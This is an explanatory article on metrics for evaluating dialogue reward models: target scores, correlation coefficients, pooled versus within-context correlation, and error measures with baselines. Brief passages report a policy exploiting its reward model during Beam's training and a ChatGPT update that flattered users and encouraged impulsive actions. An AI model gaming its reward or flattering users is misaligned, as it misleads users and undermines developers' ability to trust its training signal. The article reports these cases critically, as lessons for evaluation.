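# Evaluation Metrics for Learned Dialogue Reward Models

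## What is a dialogue reward model, and what is it compared with?

A dialogue reward model is a learned function that takes a piece of conversation and returns a number meant to represent its quality. The input may be a whole conversation or a single response together with everything said before it. Developers use the number mostly to train dialogue systems, such as telephone bus-information services, small-talk chatbots and general-purpose assistants. Before relying on a reward model, they compare its predictions with *target scores*, which are scores they have better reason to trust, such as users' own ratings. The result is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of target score they used.

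### Dialogue as a sequence of decisions

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) describes question answering, task-oriented dialogue and chitchat in these terms. At each turn, the system uses a rule called the *policy* to choose an action, usually a response, based on the conversation so far. It then receives a number called the *reward*. What counts as reward varies with the system. Extra turns count against a booking service, which should finish in few turns, but in favor of a social chatbot, whose success the survey measures by how many turns the user stays for.

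Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*, wrote the scheme out for MILABOT, a talking chatbot that a Montreal team entered in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition. At turn $t$ the system observes the dialogue history $h_t$, chooses one of $K$ candidate responses and receives a reward $r_t$. The user's next utterance then extends the history to $h_{t+1}$. The policy should maximise the *return*,

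$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $T$ is the number of turns and the discount factor $\gamma$, if it lies below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is the plain sum of the rewards. The sum matters because a response that pleases now can spoil what follows. Suppose a user wants to talk politics. A political joke may go down well for one turn and then leave the user disappointed, since the system cannot debate politics. A short news story pleases less at first, but it may lead the user to ask factual questions, which the system handles better.

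Task-oriented systems have often used a much simpler reward. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Real Users*, gave a spoken restaurant guide a reward of −1 for every turn and 20 at the end if the dialogue succeeded, so that

$$R = 20 \times \mathbb{1}_{\text{success}} - N,$$

with $N$ the number of turns. A successful six-turn call earns 14 and a failed one −6.

The success term is hard to measure with real callers. With simulated users or paid subjects, experimenters set the goal in advance, and a program can check whether the system met it. Real callers' goals are not written down. Researchers can ask callers afterwards, but many will not answer, and the answers have proved inconsistent. Paid subjects also cause errors. In the Cambridge group's experience, they strayed from the set task at least a fifth of the time, and the program then recorded a failure even though the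 system had supplied everything they asked for. The group had earlier dealt with this by keeping only the dialogues on which the user and the program agreed, which meant collecting about 850 dialogues to train on 500. Su and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict success, using simulated dialogues whose goals they knew, and then used it to score conversations with live people without access to the goal.

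### Kinds of target score

*Measured task success* is the program's check just described. A 2016 paper by Su, Gašić and colleagues, *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, gives an example of how it goes wrong. The subject's task was to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The system suggested one and gave the phone number on request, but the subject said goodbye without asking for the address. The program recorded a failure, even though the subject recorded a success and the system had made no obvious mistake.

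*Expert quality labels* come from people who review recorded dialogues. Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs and the Impact on Dialogue Policy*, used 200 calls to a bus information line, with 4,885 turns in all. Three experts rated the quality of the call up to each turn from 1 (extremely unsatisfied) to 5 (satisfied), and the median became the label, so ratings of 3, 4 and 4 give a 4. Ultes used experts because callers' own ratings vary a great deal. The reward is $5(iq - 1) - T$, where $iq$ is the label at the last turn and $T$ is the number of turns, so a ten-turn call that ends on a 4 earns 5. A final label of 5 adds 20 points, the same as success in the older formula.

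*End-of-dialogue user ratings* are the most direct evidence of what users thought, when users supply them. Alexa Prize users could rate a chat from 1 to 5 when it ended, or skip the rating by stopping the application. Serban and colleagues had 4,340 rated dialogues, and they suspected that users who left without rating had often found the system very poor or lacking a feature they expected. If so, the collected ratings overstate how much users liked the system.

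The same team also collected *crowd ratings of single responses*. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the end of a conversation with four candidate replies and rated each for appropriateness from 1 to 5. In the sample item, one speaker tells the other that their English is very poor; "But English is my native language" gets a 4 and "bye doggie" a 2. This yielded 199,678 labels. The team found that workers had been too generous to bland replies that would fit almost any conversation and become tiresome when repeated. They lowered many of those labels by hand, so the target score partly reflects the developers' opinion.

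*Automatically constructed labels* need no annotators. In *A Study on Dialogue Reward Prediction for Open-Ended Conversational Agents*, Cuayáhuitl, Ryu and colleagues (2018) took chats between two people and replaced some of one speaker's replies with random sentences from other chats. Each genuine reply counts +1 and each replacement −1. One of their eight-turn chats scores 8 when intact and −8 when every reply is random. In the random version, "i just got done watching a horror movie" is answered with "i am good how about you". They produced 149,308 labelled conversations from 17,877 originals this way. The labels measure coherence only roughly, since a dull conversation gets the same score as a delightful one if both are intact and equally long.

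*Preferences* record only which of two responses to the same history a person judges better. They are appealing because people are better at relative judgements than at absolute scores, as Su and colleagues noted in the 2016 paper, but people still disagree with each other. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the company Reflection's assistant, Beam, describes using five annotators for each pair and taking the mean of the three who agreed most as the target.

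### Turn level and dialogue level

Measured task success and end-of-dialogue ratings apply only to whole dialogues. Crowd ratings apply to single responses, as do the +1 and −1 labels before they are summed. Preferences can compare two responses or two complete dialogues. Experts give a quality label at every turn, but each label covers the whole dialogue up to that turn, so a 2 at turn nine may reflect a problem at turn three. Averaging any of these over a system's conversations gives a system-level score.

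A policy chooses one response at a time, so developers who have only whole-dialogue ratings must decide how to assign them to individual turns. Serban and colleagues took the simplest approach and trained their reward model to predict the final user score from every turn of the dialogue. If nine good replies are followed by one misunderstanding that annoys the user into giving a 1, the model gets ten training examples labelled 1. Nine of those labels are wrong, and nothing in them shows which turn earned the rating. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotionally difficult conversations, identifies the same fault in the common practice of giving one final reward to all turns. It instead gets a signal for each turn from a simulated user whose emotional state changes after each reply.

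Copied ratings are still somewhat informative, because over enough dialogues, replies that tend to occur in well-rated conversations will get higher ratings on average. But 4,340 dialogues is not many, and the user scores also depended on speech recognition, the user's mood and who else was in the room. Serban and colleagues described the choice as a trade-off between crowd ratings, which are plentiful and steady but do not reflect satisfaction with an entire conversation, and user scores, which do reflect it but are very noisy.

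Other methods estimate how much each turn contributed to the rating. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation with Local Implicit* (2024) treats the rating as a sum of unknown turn rewards and fits a model whose outputs add up to it. This requires patterns across many dialogues, since a single rating of 4 over two turns could be 4 + 0 or 2 + 2. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward* (2025) has a language model read the transcript and propose the split, then trains a small reward model on the result. Human evaluators preferred the conversations this produced to those from earlier splitting methods. The turn scores are still the language model's guesses, because the user rated only the whole dialogue.

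### Four uses of a score

The simplest use of a reward model is choosing among candidate responses. MILABOT had 22 response generators, and for most turns a scoring model ranked their proposals and the system spoke the top one. *Best-of-n* applies the same method to a single language model, sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning goes further by changing the policy itself. The version now common for assistants is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: (1) train a language model that can follow users' questions, (2) train a reward model on human preferences, and (3) sample responses, score them with the reward model and adjust the language model towards higher scores. The reward model is a proxy for the true objective, and its errors shape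 the policy during the third step.

Monitoring a dialogue system with a reward model does not change the system's policy. Su and colleagues suggested in 2015 that a success predictor could help determine when a hand-written telephone system should pass a failing call to a human.

These uses do not all need the same kind of accuracy. Take an invented caller whose train to Leeds has been cancelled and who asks whether she can still get there tonight. Three replies are possible, and two reward models score them:

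| Reply | Caller's rating | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a later train via York and its platform | 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Says there are later trains and to check the timetable | 3 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Offers a ticket for tomorrow | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 2.67 | 1.5 | 2.67 |

Model A's scores are far from the true values, but they put the replies in the right order, so a system using them gives the best answer. A system using Model B's scores refers the caller to the timetable instead. Now suppose the railway had given each reply to a third of its callers and wanted to know their average satisfaction. Model B's scores would give exactly the right average, while Model A's would give one that is far too low. Choosing a response only requires the best candidate to be ranked first, but reporting average satisfaction requires correct values, though individual errors may cancel out.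 Reinforcement learning can also depend on the differences between scores.

### How developers score today's assistants

Current reward models are either discriminative or generative. A discriminative model outputs a number directly, while a generative one is a language model that writes a judgement from which the developer extracts a score. *RRC* (2026) compares the two after training both on the same 40,500 human-labelled preference examples. The generative model was also trained on the annotators' written comparisons. Instead of training a reward model, developers can prompt a language model with a list of criteria, which is called LLM-as-a-judge.

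Many training recipes combine several reward signals. In *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's open training recipe, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) start with mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. They then use a language-model judge with a rubric for instruction following, and leave the preference reward for open-ended quality until last because they consider it the easiest to exploit. The *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes preference comparisons as the main signal for training a spoken assistant, with rubric scores added for coherence across turns and faithfulness to what the user said earlier.

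To train Beam for general helpfulness, Reflection used a generative reward model that compares the policy's answer with a fixed reference answer on nine attributes, such as correctness, focus and tone, and returns one of five levels. Scoring each answer on its own worked worse because the scores fell within about a quarter of the available range. In this part of the training, Reflection cut each conversation down to the user's first message, so the reward applies to a single response and does not measure how a conversation develops.

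### Three separate questions

A dialogue reward model can be evaluated on whether it predicts the target score, whether that score reflects what users value, and whether training on the model improves the policy. Published tests mostly measure prediction, and good prediction does not establish the other two. For example, a model could spot every randomly replaced reply in the data of Cuayáhuitl and colleagues and still be no help in telling a satisfied user from a bored one. Serban and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know whether their crowd ratings tracked the real Alexa user scores they wanted to raise.

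Training is a further difficulty because the policy changes and starts to produce responses unlike those in the test. With the first version of Beam's recipe, quality on a separate automated evaluation peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. With the final version, quality rose throughout training. The automated evaluation predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with a rival model, GLM-5.2, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%. This close match is reassuring about the evaluation, which Reflection kept recalibrating against new human labels, but it comes from one comparison between two systems.

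An April 2025 update to ChatGPT shows that a reward signal can misrepresent users' values even when users supply the data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the thumbs signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so even a reward model that predicted every click perfectly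 would have had the same bias.

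## What does correlation with human scores show?

A common way to test a reward model is to run it on responses or dialogues that people have already scored and correlate its scores with theirs. A high coefficient means that the two sets of scores tend to rise and fall together across the test items. Two models with the same coefficient can still differ greatly in usefulness, mostly because the coefficient depends on which items the researchers pooled before computing it.

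### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

For $n$ items with predictions $x_i$ and target scores $y_i$, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. An item raises the numerator if its prediction and its target score lie on the same side of their averages, and lowers it if they lie on opposite sides. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. Since the formula subtracts the averages and divides by the spreads, adding a constant to every prediction changes nothing, and neither does multiplying them all by a positive number. A model could predict 2.1 for every response that people rate 1, 2.2 for every 2, and so on up to 2.5 for every 5. Its correlation would be perfect, and it would still be 2.5 points too low on the best responses.

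Spearman's coefficient is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s rank among the predictions and its rank among the target scores. Any transformation that preserves the order of the predictions leaves $\rho$ unchanged. Predictions of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 for responses rated 1 to 5 have a Spearman correlation of 1 but a Pearson correlation of only 0.76.

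Kendall's coefficient works on pairs of items. With $C$ pairs that the model puts in the same order as the target scores and $D$ pairs that it puts in the opposite order, the usual version is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_x)(C+D+T_y)}}.$$

Here $T_x$ counts the pairs tied only in the predictions and $T_y$ those tied only in the target scores. As with Spearman's correlation, order-preserving transformations do not change $\tau_b$, but ties do affect it. If people rate four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a model scores them 1, 1, 2 and 2, the model puts no pair in the wrong order, yet $\tau_b$ is 0.82.

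Rank measures ignore the size of differences, so swapping two nearly equal neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation as much as swapping two very unequal ones. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) reports that the organisers of a yearly machine-translation contest switched to Pearson for comparing whole systems in 2014 because many of the systems had almost the same score, and rank measures heavily penalised any metric that ordered them differently.

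All three coefficients are undefined when either set of scores is constant, because the denominator is then zero. This happened in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), where a language-model judge gave every response the top mark for being understandable. The human judges also gave high marks with little variation, so the two sides agreed almost completely, but no correlation could be calculated.

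### Pooled and within-context correlation

Suppose a test has two dialogue contexts with two candidate responses each. People score the responses 1 and 2 in the first context and 4 and 5 in the second. The model predicts 2 and 1 in the first and 5 and 4 in the second. Over all four responses, the Pearson correlation is 0.8, which most readers would call strong. The rank correlations are lower but still positive, at 0.6 for Spearman and 0.33 for Kendall. Yet the model scores the worse response higher in both contexts, so a system that used it to choose replies would be wrong every time.

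The coefficient is high because the model recognises that the second context has better responses than the first. Pooled correlation mixes this ability with the ability to tell responses to the same context apart. The mixture can be written out exactly. Let $b_x$ and $b_y$ be the shares of the variance in the predictions and in the target scores that come from differences between context averages. Then

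$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{b_x b_y} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-b_x)(1-b_y)}.$$

$r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the context averages, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between what remains of each score after subtracting its context's average. In the example, both shares are 0.9, $r_{\text{between}} = 1$ and $r_{\text{within}} = -1$, so $r = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Moving the contexts further apart raises the pooled correlation. If the second context's scores were 101 and 102, with predictions of 102 and 101, the pooled correlation would exceed 0.999, but the model would still rank the worse response higher in both contexts.

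Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the same effect in a realistic setting. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare assistants' answers, with four candidate responses to each. GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100. The pooled correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. About 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts. With these shares, the formula shows that within-prompt correlation contributes only about 0.06 of the pooled 0.47.

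The effect on best-of-4 selection was large. Landesberg compared picking a response at random, by the judge's score and by the reference score. The judge achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that selecting by reference score did. It picked the best candidate 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Landesberg used the reference scores supplied with the responses and calls them proxies for true quality, so the study is not strictly a test against human ratings. The same arithmetic applies wherever the scores came from, though the size of the gap may depend on their source.

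The gap also varied between judges. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a pooled correlation of 0.87 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.70, and captured 69% of the possible improvement. Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations of 0.47 and 0.27, and captured 24%. The pooled correlation was higher for all five judges tested, but it doesn't have to be, because under the formula a judge can be good at comparing responses and poor at comparing contexts. For example, a judge that gave every context the same average score would have no between-context correlation but might still choose the best response every time.

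Pooling has statistical support. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, compared 12 ways of correlating automatic scores with human ones, using 32 automatic scorers on 30 sets of human scores. They ranked the scorers on a random half of each set's inputs and again on the other half, then compared the rankings. Pooled Pearson gave the most repeatable rankings, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.77 between the halves, and was best at detecting differences between scorers. These are good reasons to prefer it when data are scarce and the pooled correlation is the quantity of interest. But a repeatable ranking does not show that the top scorer chooses better responses, and variation between contexts can be just as repeatable as variation within them.

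Researchers can compute the within-context correlation in two ways. Landesberg subtracted each context's average from both sets of scores and correlated all the remainders, which gives more weight to contexts whose scores vary more. Gao and colleagues' method computes a coefficient for each context and averages the coefficients, which weights contexts equally. With two candidates per context, each coefficient can only be 1 or −1, or undefined if there is a tie, so the second method works better with more candidates.

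### The range of quality in the test

A reward model's correlation also depends on how much the tested responses differ in quality. Suppose each prediction equals the target score plus an error that is unrelated to it. If the target scores have standard deviation $s$ and the errors have standard deviation $e$, then

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

A model that makes errors of the same size on two tests can have different correlations with the target scores. With errors of size 1, the correlation is 0.89 on a test whose target scores have a standard deviation of 2, and 0.45 on a test where the standard deviation is 0.5.

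Landesberg's data included a deliberately unhelpful fifth response to each prompt, which the main analysis left out. Adding it raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, but the judge was no better at comparing the four ordinary responses. For pairs of ordinary responses that were not tied on either the judge's scores or the reference scores, the two sets of scores agreed on the better response 67.6% of the time, as before. They agreed 98.2% of the time when the pair included an unhelpful response.

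The right range of reply quality depends on how the reward model will be used. A developer who wants to filter out broken replies should include broken replies in the test. Someone choosing among several samples from one good language model needs a test with similar candidates, where the coefficient will usually be lower. The range can also shift during reinforcement learning, because once the policy stops producing bad responses, only the harder comparisons remain.

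The kind of response can affect the correlation even apart from the range. In the role-play study, Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings of overall quality correlated with human ratings at 0.632 on replies written by people and at −0.001 on replies written by language models. Adding more examples, chosen partly at random, to the judge's prompt eventually raised the second correlation to 0.659. Testing the original judge only on human writing would have missed its failure on the kind of replies a dialogue system produces.

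### Averages and ties

System-level correlations, which compare the average scores of whole systems, are often much higher than correlations over single responses. Most of this difference follows from the formula for the range effect, because averaging $m$ responses per system shrinks the standard deviation of independent errors from $e$ to $e/\sqrt{m}$. Suppose systems differ in true average quality with a standard deviation of 0.3, and errors on single responses have a standard deviation of 1. The expected correlation is about 0.29 with one response per system and about 0.95 with 100.

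Real judges show the same pattern. In Gao and colleagues' data, GPT-4 Turbo's scores on a 1-to-5 scale had an average correlation with human scores of 0.92 at the system level, but only 0.31 within the outputs of a single system. *CUS-QA* (2025), a question-answering benchmark, reports correlations above 0.95 in most conditions for a Llama 3.3 judge on system averages, compared with roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for language-model judges on individual answers. High system-level agreement is useful for ranking systems, but it is weak evidence for a training signal, because the policy is rewarded for individual responses or dialogues, where errors have not been averaged out. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which concerns the evaluation of search engines, therefore recommends checking agreement on individual labels too. As *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) points out, even agreement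 on individual labels does not show whether the judge and the human raters find the same responses hard to score.

Averaging does not remove errors that all of a system's responses share. If a judge favours long answers and one system always writes them, scoring more of that system's responses makes its average more precise but still too high.

Dialogue studies also tend to compare very few systems. With five, Spearman's coefficient moves in steps of 0.1, and a random ordering has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the human ranking perfectly. If the two sets of averages are unrelated and normally distributed, their Pearson correlation still falls beyond ±0.88 about one time in twenty. One of Gao and colleagues' sources is a collection of human-rated dialogues with five systems and 60 inputs in each of two subsets. They used system-level Spearman to rank automatic scorers by how well they predicted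 engagingness. Results from the two halves of the inputs correlated at 0.89 in one subset, which makes the method reliable there, but at only 0.13 in the other, which makes it close to useless.

Tied predictions add another distortion. Language-model judges tend to use only a few round numbers. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 could choose from 101 values but used about 20, so two responses to the same prompt got the same score in about two-thirds of comparisons. At least two candidates shared the top score in 99% of cases, and the choice among them was random. This can erase much of the benefit of having a good candidate. If four responses are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, the expected result is about 0.74 rather than 0.90.

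Some of the lost information can be recovered. Gao and colleagues first had GPT-4 Turbo score each output once from 1 to 5, then averaged ten scores per output from 0 to 100. Ties fell from 45% to 2%, and the pooled correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.58. The system-level correlation rose only from 0.92 to 0.93, because averaging over many outputs had already smoothed out the coarse scores. Landesberg had GPT-5 compare two responses directly instead of scoring each alone, which reduced ties from 60% to 4% on the same pairs and raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%. But in smaller tests that compared every pair among four candidates, direct comparison did worse than separate scores (12% against 26% for GPT-4.1 mini, and 69% against 80% for GPT-5).

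Rescaling the scores afterwards does not help with selection either. Landesberg fitted order-preserving corrections to the scores of five judges, which raised their pooled Pearson correlations by about 23% on average. The captured improvement hardly changed, because the corrections could not reverse the order of any two responses.

### Predicting constructed dialogue scores

An early study of chatbot rewards shows how much a correlation depends on the target. In 2018, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues used Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which pairs of people talk about themselves. They made $T+1$ versions of each $T$-turn conversation, replacing the first $n$ replies in version $n$ with random ones. Each real reply counted +1 and each random one −1, so version $n$ scored $T - 2n$. This turned the 999 test conversations into 8,704.

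They then trained recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to predict the score from histories of different lengths. Each sentence entered the network as an average of its word vectors. They trained ten networks for each length and plotted the test results of the one that did best on separate validation data:

| Sentences of history | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
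| Pearson correlation with the constructed score | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The average over all ten networks was also highest at 25 sentences. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues concluded that chatbots should use long histories, unlike earlier systems that used only two sentences or turns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots Using Clustered Actions and Human-Likeness Rewards* (Cuayáhuitl, Choi and colleagues, 2019) reports the same pattern on the same kind of labels.

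The labelling rule probably accounts for much of this pattern. The score counts random replies over the entire conversation, so a network that receives only part of the conversation does not receive all the replies it has to count. The test conversations averaged 7.8 turns, or about 16 sentences, so a window of 25 sentences covers most of them completely, and a window of 50 adds little except padding. Short windows are also at a disadvantage if they contain the latest sentences, because the program replaced replies from the beginning of the conversation onwards, so the final reply is random only when every reply is. People might need much less context than this, or more, to rate the quality of a reply.

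MILABOT's response scorer reached a correlation of 0.40 with human ratings. This predictor's target was a constructed label, which has none of the noise of a human rating, so its higher correlation also doesn't show that it is twice as good.

### Testing the constructed score against people

In *Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots*, Cuayáhuitl, Lee and colleagues (2019) had 15 judges rate 500 dialogues for fluency, engagingness and consistency on a scale from 1 to 5. The dialogues were five versions of each of 100 Persona-Chat conversations, with a different agent supplying one speaker's replies in each version. The Pearson correlation between dialogue rewards and average human ratings was between 0.90 and 0.91 for all three qualities.

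Two of the five agents were reference points. One always gave the real human reply and the other gave random ones. The average rewards on the full test set of 999 dialogues were:

| Agent | Average dialogue reward |
|---|---|
| Real human replies | 7.78 |
| Ensemble of 100 trained agents | −2.89 |
| Sequence-to-sequence model | −5.70 |
| Single trained agent | −6.48 |
| Random replies | −7.06 |

The average for the human replies is far from the other four and alone accounts for about three-quarters of the variance among these five averages. Judges who did little more than distinguish a real conversation from a broken one would therefore produce a high correlation. The result supports the claim that the reward separates coherent conversations from incoherent ones, which is useful in a label that is free to produce. It is much weaker evidence that the reward can tell a good conversation from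 a slightly better one, which training requires once a chatbot is reasonably coherent. Correlations within each agent's dialogues, or over the three trained agents alone, would test that better.

Ranking the five agents by reward gave the same order as ranking them by human ratings. The real and random replies were almost certain to come first and last, so the informative part is the order of the middle three, which a random ranking would get right one time in six.

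It is also unclear whether the 0.90 correlation is for a learned reward model. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues describe the rewards in the text as "derived from our reward function", which suggests the +1 and −1 rule, but in the plot caption they call them "predicted dialogue rewards". Most of the evidence favours the rule. When they define it, they say that this experiment evaluates it. They also added random noise to the plotted rewards to make the points easier to see, which is more useful for whole-number scores that would otherwise overlap than for a network's continuous outputs.

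The averages in the table also fit the rule. If an agent chooses the real reply in a fraction $p$ of its turns, the rule gives an average reward of about $7.78 \times (2p - 1)$. The ensemble chose the real reply 31.7% of the time, so the rule gives −2.85, and the reported average is −2.89. The same calculation gives −5.73 for the sequence-to-sequence model and −6.49 for the single agent, both within 0.03 of the reported figures. The averages therefore come from the rule, but the plots may not, because the group also had a trained predictor, which the ensemble used to choose among its 100 agents.

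If the plots do show the rule, the two studies measured different relationships. In the 2018 study, a network's predictions correlated with the constructed score at 0.81, and in the 2019 study, the constructed score correlated with human ratings at about 0.90. These figures don't determine the correlation between the network's predictions and human ratings, which could be anywhere from about 0.47 to 0.98 even if both figures held for the same dialogues.

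## What do error measures show that correlation does not?

Correlation leaves out how far each prediction lies from its target score. Error measures average that distance. For $n$ items with predictions $x_i$ and target scores $y_i$, the two most common are the mean squared error and the mean absolute error:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2, \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |x_i-y_i|.$$

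MSE is in squared rating points, so researchers often report its square root, RMSE, which is in rating points. Taking the root doesn't change how models rank, as Hodson explains in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)* (2022).

RMSE is more sensitive than MAE to occasional large mistakes. Suppose one model is off by 0.4 on each of ten dialogues, while another gets nine exactly right but gives a 5 to the tenth, which the user rated 1. Both have an MAE of 0.4, but the first has an RMSE of 0.4 and the second 1.26. The abstract of *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* states that squared RMSE equals squared MAE plus the variance of the absolute errors.

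Hodson argues that the choice between RMSE and MAE should depend on the expected distribution of the errors. RMSE suits normally distributed errors, and MAE is less sensitive to outliers. With a reward model, the source of the outliers also matters. MAE is appropriate if a few users pressed the wrong key, because it gives those errors less weight. But a developer who plans to train on the model's scores needs to know if it gives top marks to terrible dialogues, and RMSE is more likely to reveal this.

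### The constant baseline

These figures are hard to interpret unless we know how much the target scores vary. *CAUSE* (Abolghasemi, Ren and colleagues, 2024) lists the satisfaction ratings for MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about bookings and travel. The counts for ratings 1 to 5 are 12, 725, 11,141, 669 and 6. A predictor that always outputs the average, 2.99, has an RMSE of 0.34 on these ratings. A model with an RMSE of 0.4 would do worse than this *constant baseline*, which doesn't use the dialogue, even though the model would sound accurate.

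The baseline's MSE is simply the variance of the target scores. Explained variance, or $R^2$, compares a model with it directly:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{constant}}}.$$

A perfect model has an $R^2$ of 1, a model that only matches the constant has an $R^2$ of 0, and a worse one has a negative $R^2$. Weather forecasters call this kind of comparison *skill*, which the guide *Forecast verification* defines as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, generally an unskilled one. Evaluations should still report the error and the baseline alongside $R^2$, because the same error can produce very different $R^2$ values. An RMSE of 0.5 gives an $R^2$ of 0.88 on ratings with a variance of 2, but about −1.1 on the MultiWOZ ratings. MAE needs a different baseline, the median, because it is the constant with the lowest absolute error. Always predicting the MultiWOZ median of 3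 gives an MAE of 0.11.

Some authors also write $R^2$ for the square of the Pearson correlation, which equals the coefficient of determination only when no shift or rescaling of the predictions would lower the MSE.

A baseline that predicts one constant for the whole test can also be too easy to beat. In the earlier example, the human scores are 1 and 2 in the first context and 4 and 5 in the second, and the model predicts 2 and 1, then 5 and 4. The model's MSE is 1 and the constant baseline's is 2.5, so $R^2$ is 0.6. A stricter baseline, which gives both responses in a context the average human score for that context, has an MSE of only 0.25. The model's MSE is four times as high, which is consistent with it picking the wrong response in both contexts.

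### Three parts of the squared error

MSE mixes several kinds of mistake, but simple algebra separates them. The average of the squared errors equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors:

$$\text{MSE} = (\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2 + \text{Var}(x-y).$$

Let $s_x$ and $s_y$ be the standard deviations of the predictions and the target scores (dividing by $n$), and let $r$ be their Pearson correlation. The variance of a difference is $s_x^2 + s_y^2 - 2r s_x s_y$. Subtracting and adding $2s_xs_y$ turns this into $(s_x-s_y)^2 + 2s_xs_y(1-r)$, so

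$$\text{MSE} = (\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2 + (s_x-s_y)^2 + 2s_xs_y(1-r).$$

The first term measures a shift in the predictions, and the second measures an error in their spread. Only the third depends on the correlation. Hydrologists have used similar splits to diagnose errors in river flow predictions. Hodson, Over and Foks (2021), in *Mean squared error, deconstructed*, recommend breaking MSE into interpretable parts.

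Suppose people rate five responses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Predictor A scores the same responses 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4, and Predictor B scores them 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4.

| Predictor | Pearson | Shift term | Spread term | Correlation term | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.04 | 1.62 | 0 | 1.66 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Constant baseline (always 3) | undefined | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

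B has about a quarter of A's error, and its $R^2$ is 0.80, compared with 0.17 for A. But A gives its highest score to the best response and B to the second best, so a system choosing among these five responses should use A. Multiplying A's predictions by 10 and subtracting 29 would remove all of A's error, while the best rescaling and shift of B's predictions would lower its MSE only from 0.40 to 0.38.

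The position of a mistake in the ranking matters too. If B had swapped the two worst responses instead of the two best, its MSE and correlation would be the same, but it would rank the best response first.

The split also helps in interpreting training curves. In *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict numerical scores on eight standard datasets. Each time, the correlation levelled off before the MSE stopped falling. A network can lower its MSE by matching the average and spread of the targets without getting better at ordering them. A reward model's error can therefore fall even if the model isn't learning to rank responses.

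### Why predictions crowd towards the average

Minimising squared error discourages extreme predictions. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between ten dialogues, and users rated half of them 3 and half 5. Predicting 4 for all ten gives an MSE of 1, while predicting 5 gives 2. In general, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average rating of the dialogues the model cannot distinguish. For absolute error, it is the median. If 60% of users would rate a dialogue 5 and the other 40% would rate it 1, the best prediction is 3.4 under squared error but 5 under absolute error.

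Ratings also depend on things the transcript does not record, such as the user's mood. The model cannot predict this variation, so its predictions vary less than the ratings do. When the shift and scale minimize squared error, $s_x = r s_y$. With a correlation of 0.4, which MILABOT's scorer achieved, and ratings of variance 2, the predictions should have a standard deviation of 0.57, compared with 1.41 for the ratings. The MSE is then 1.68.

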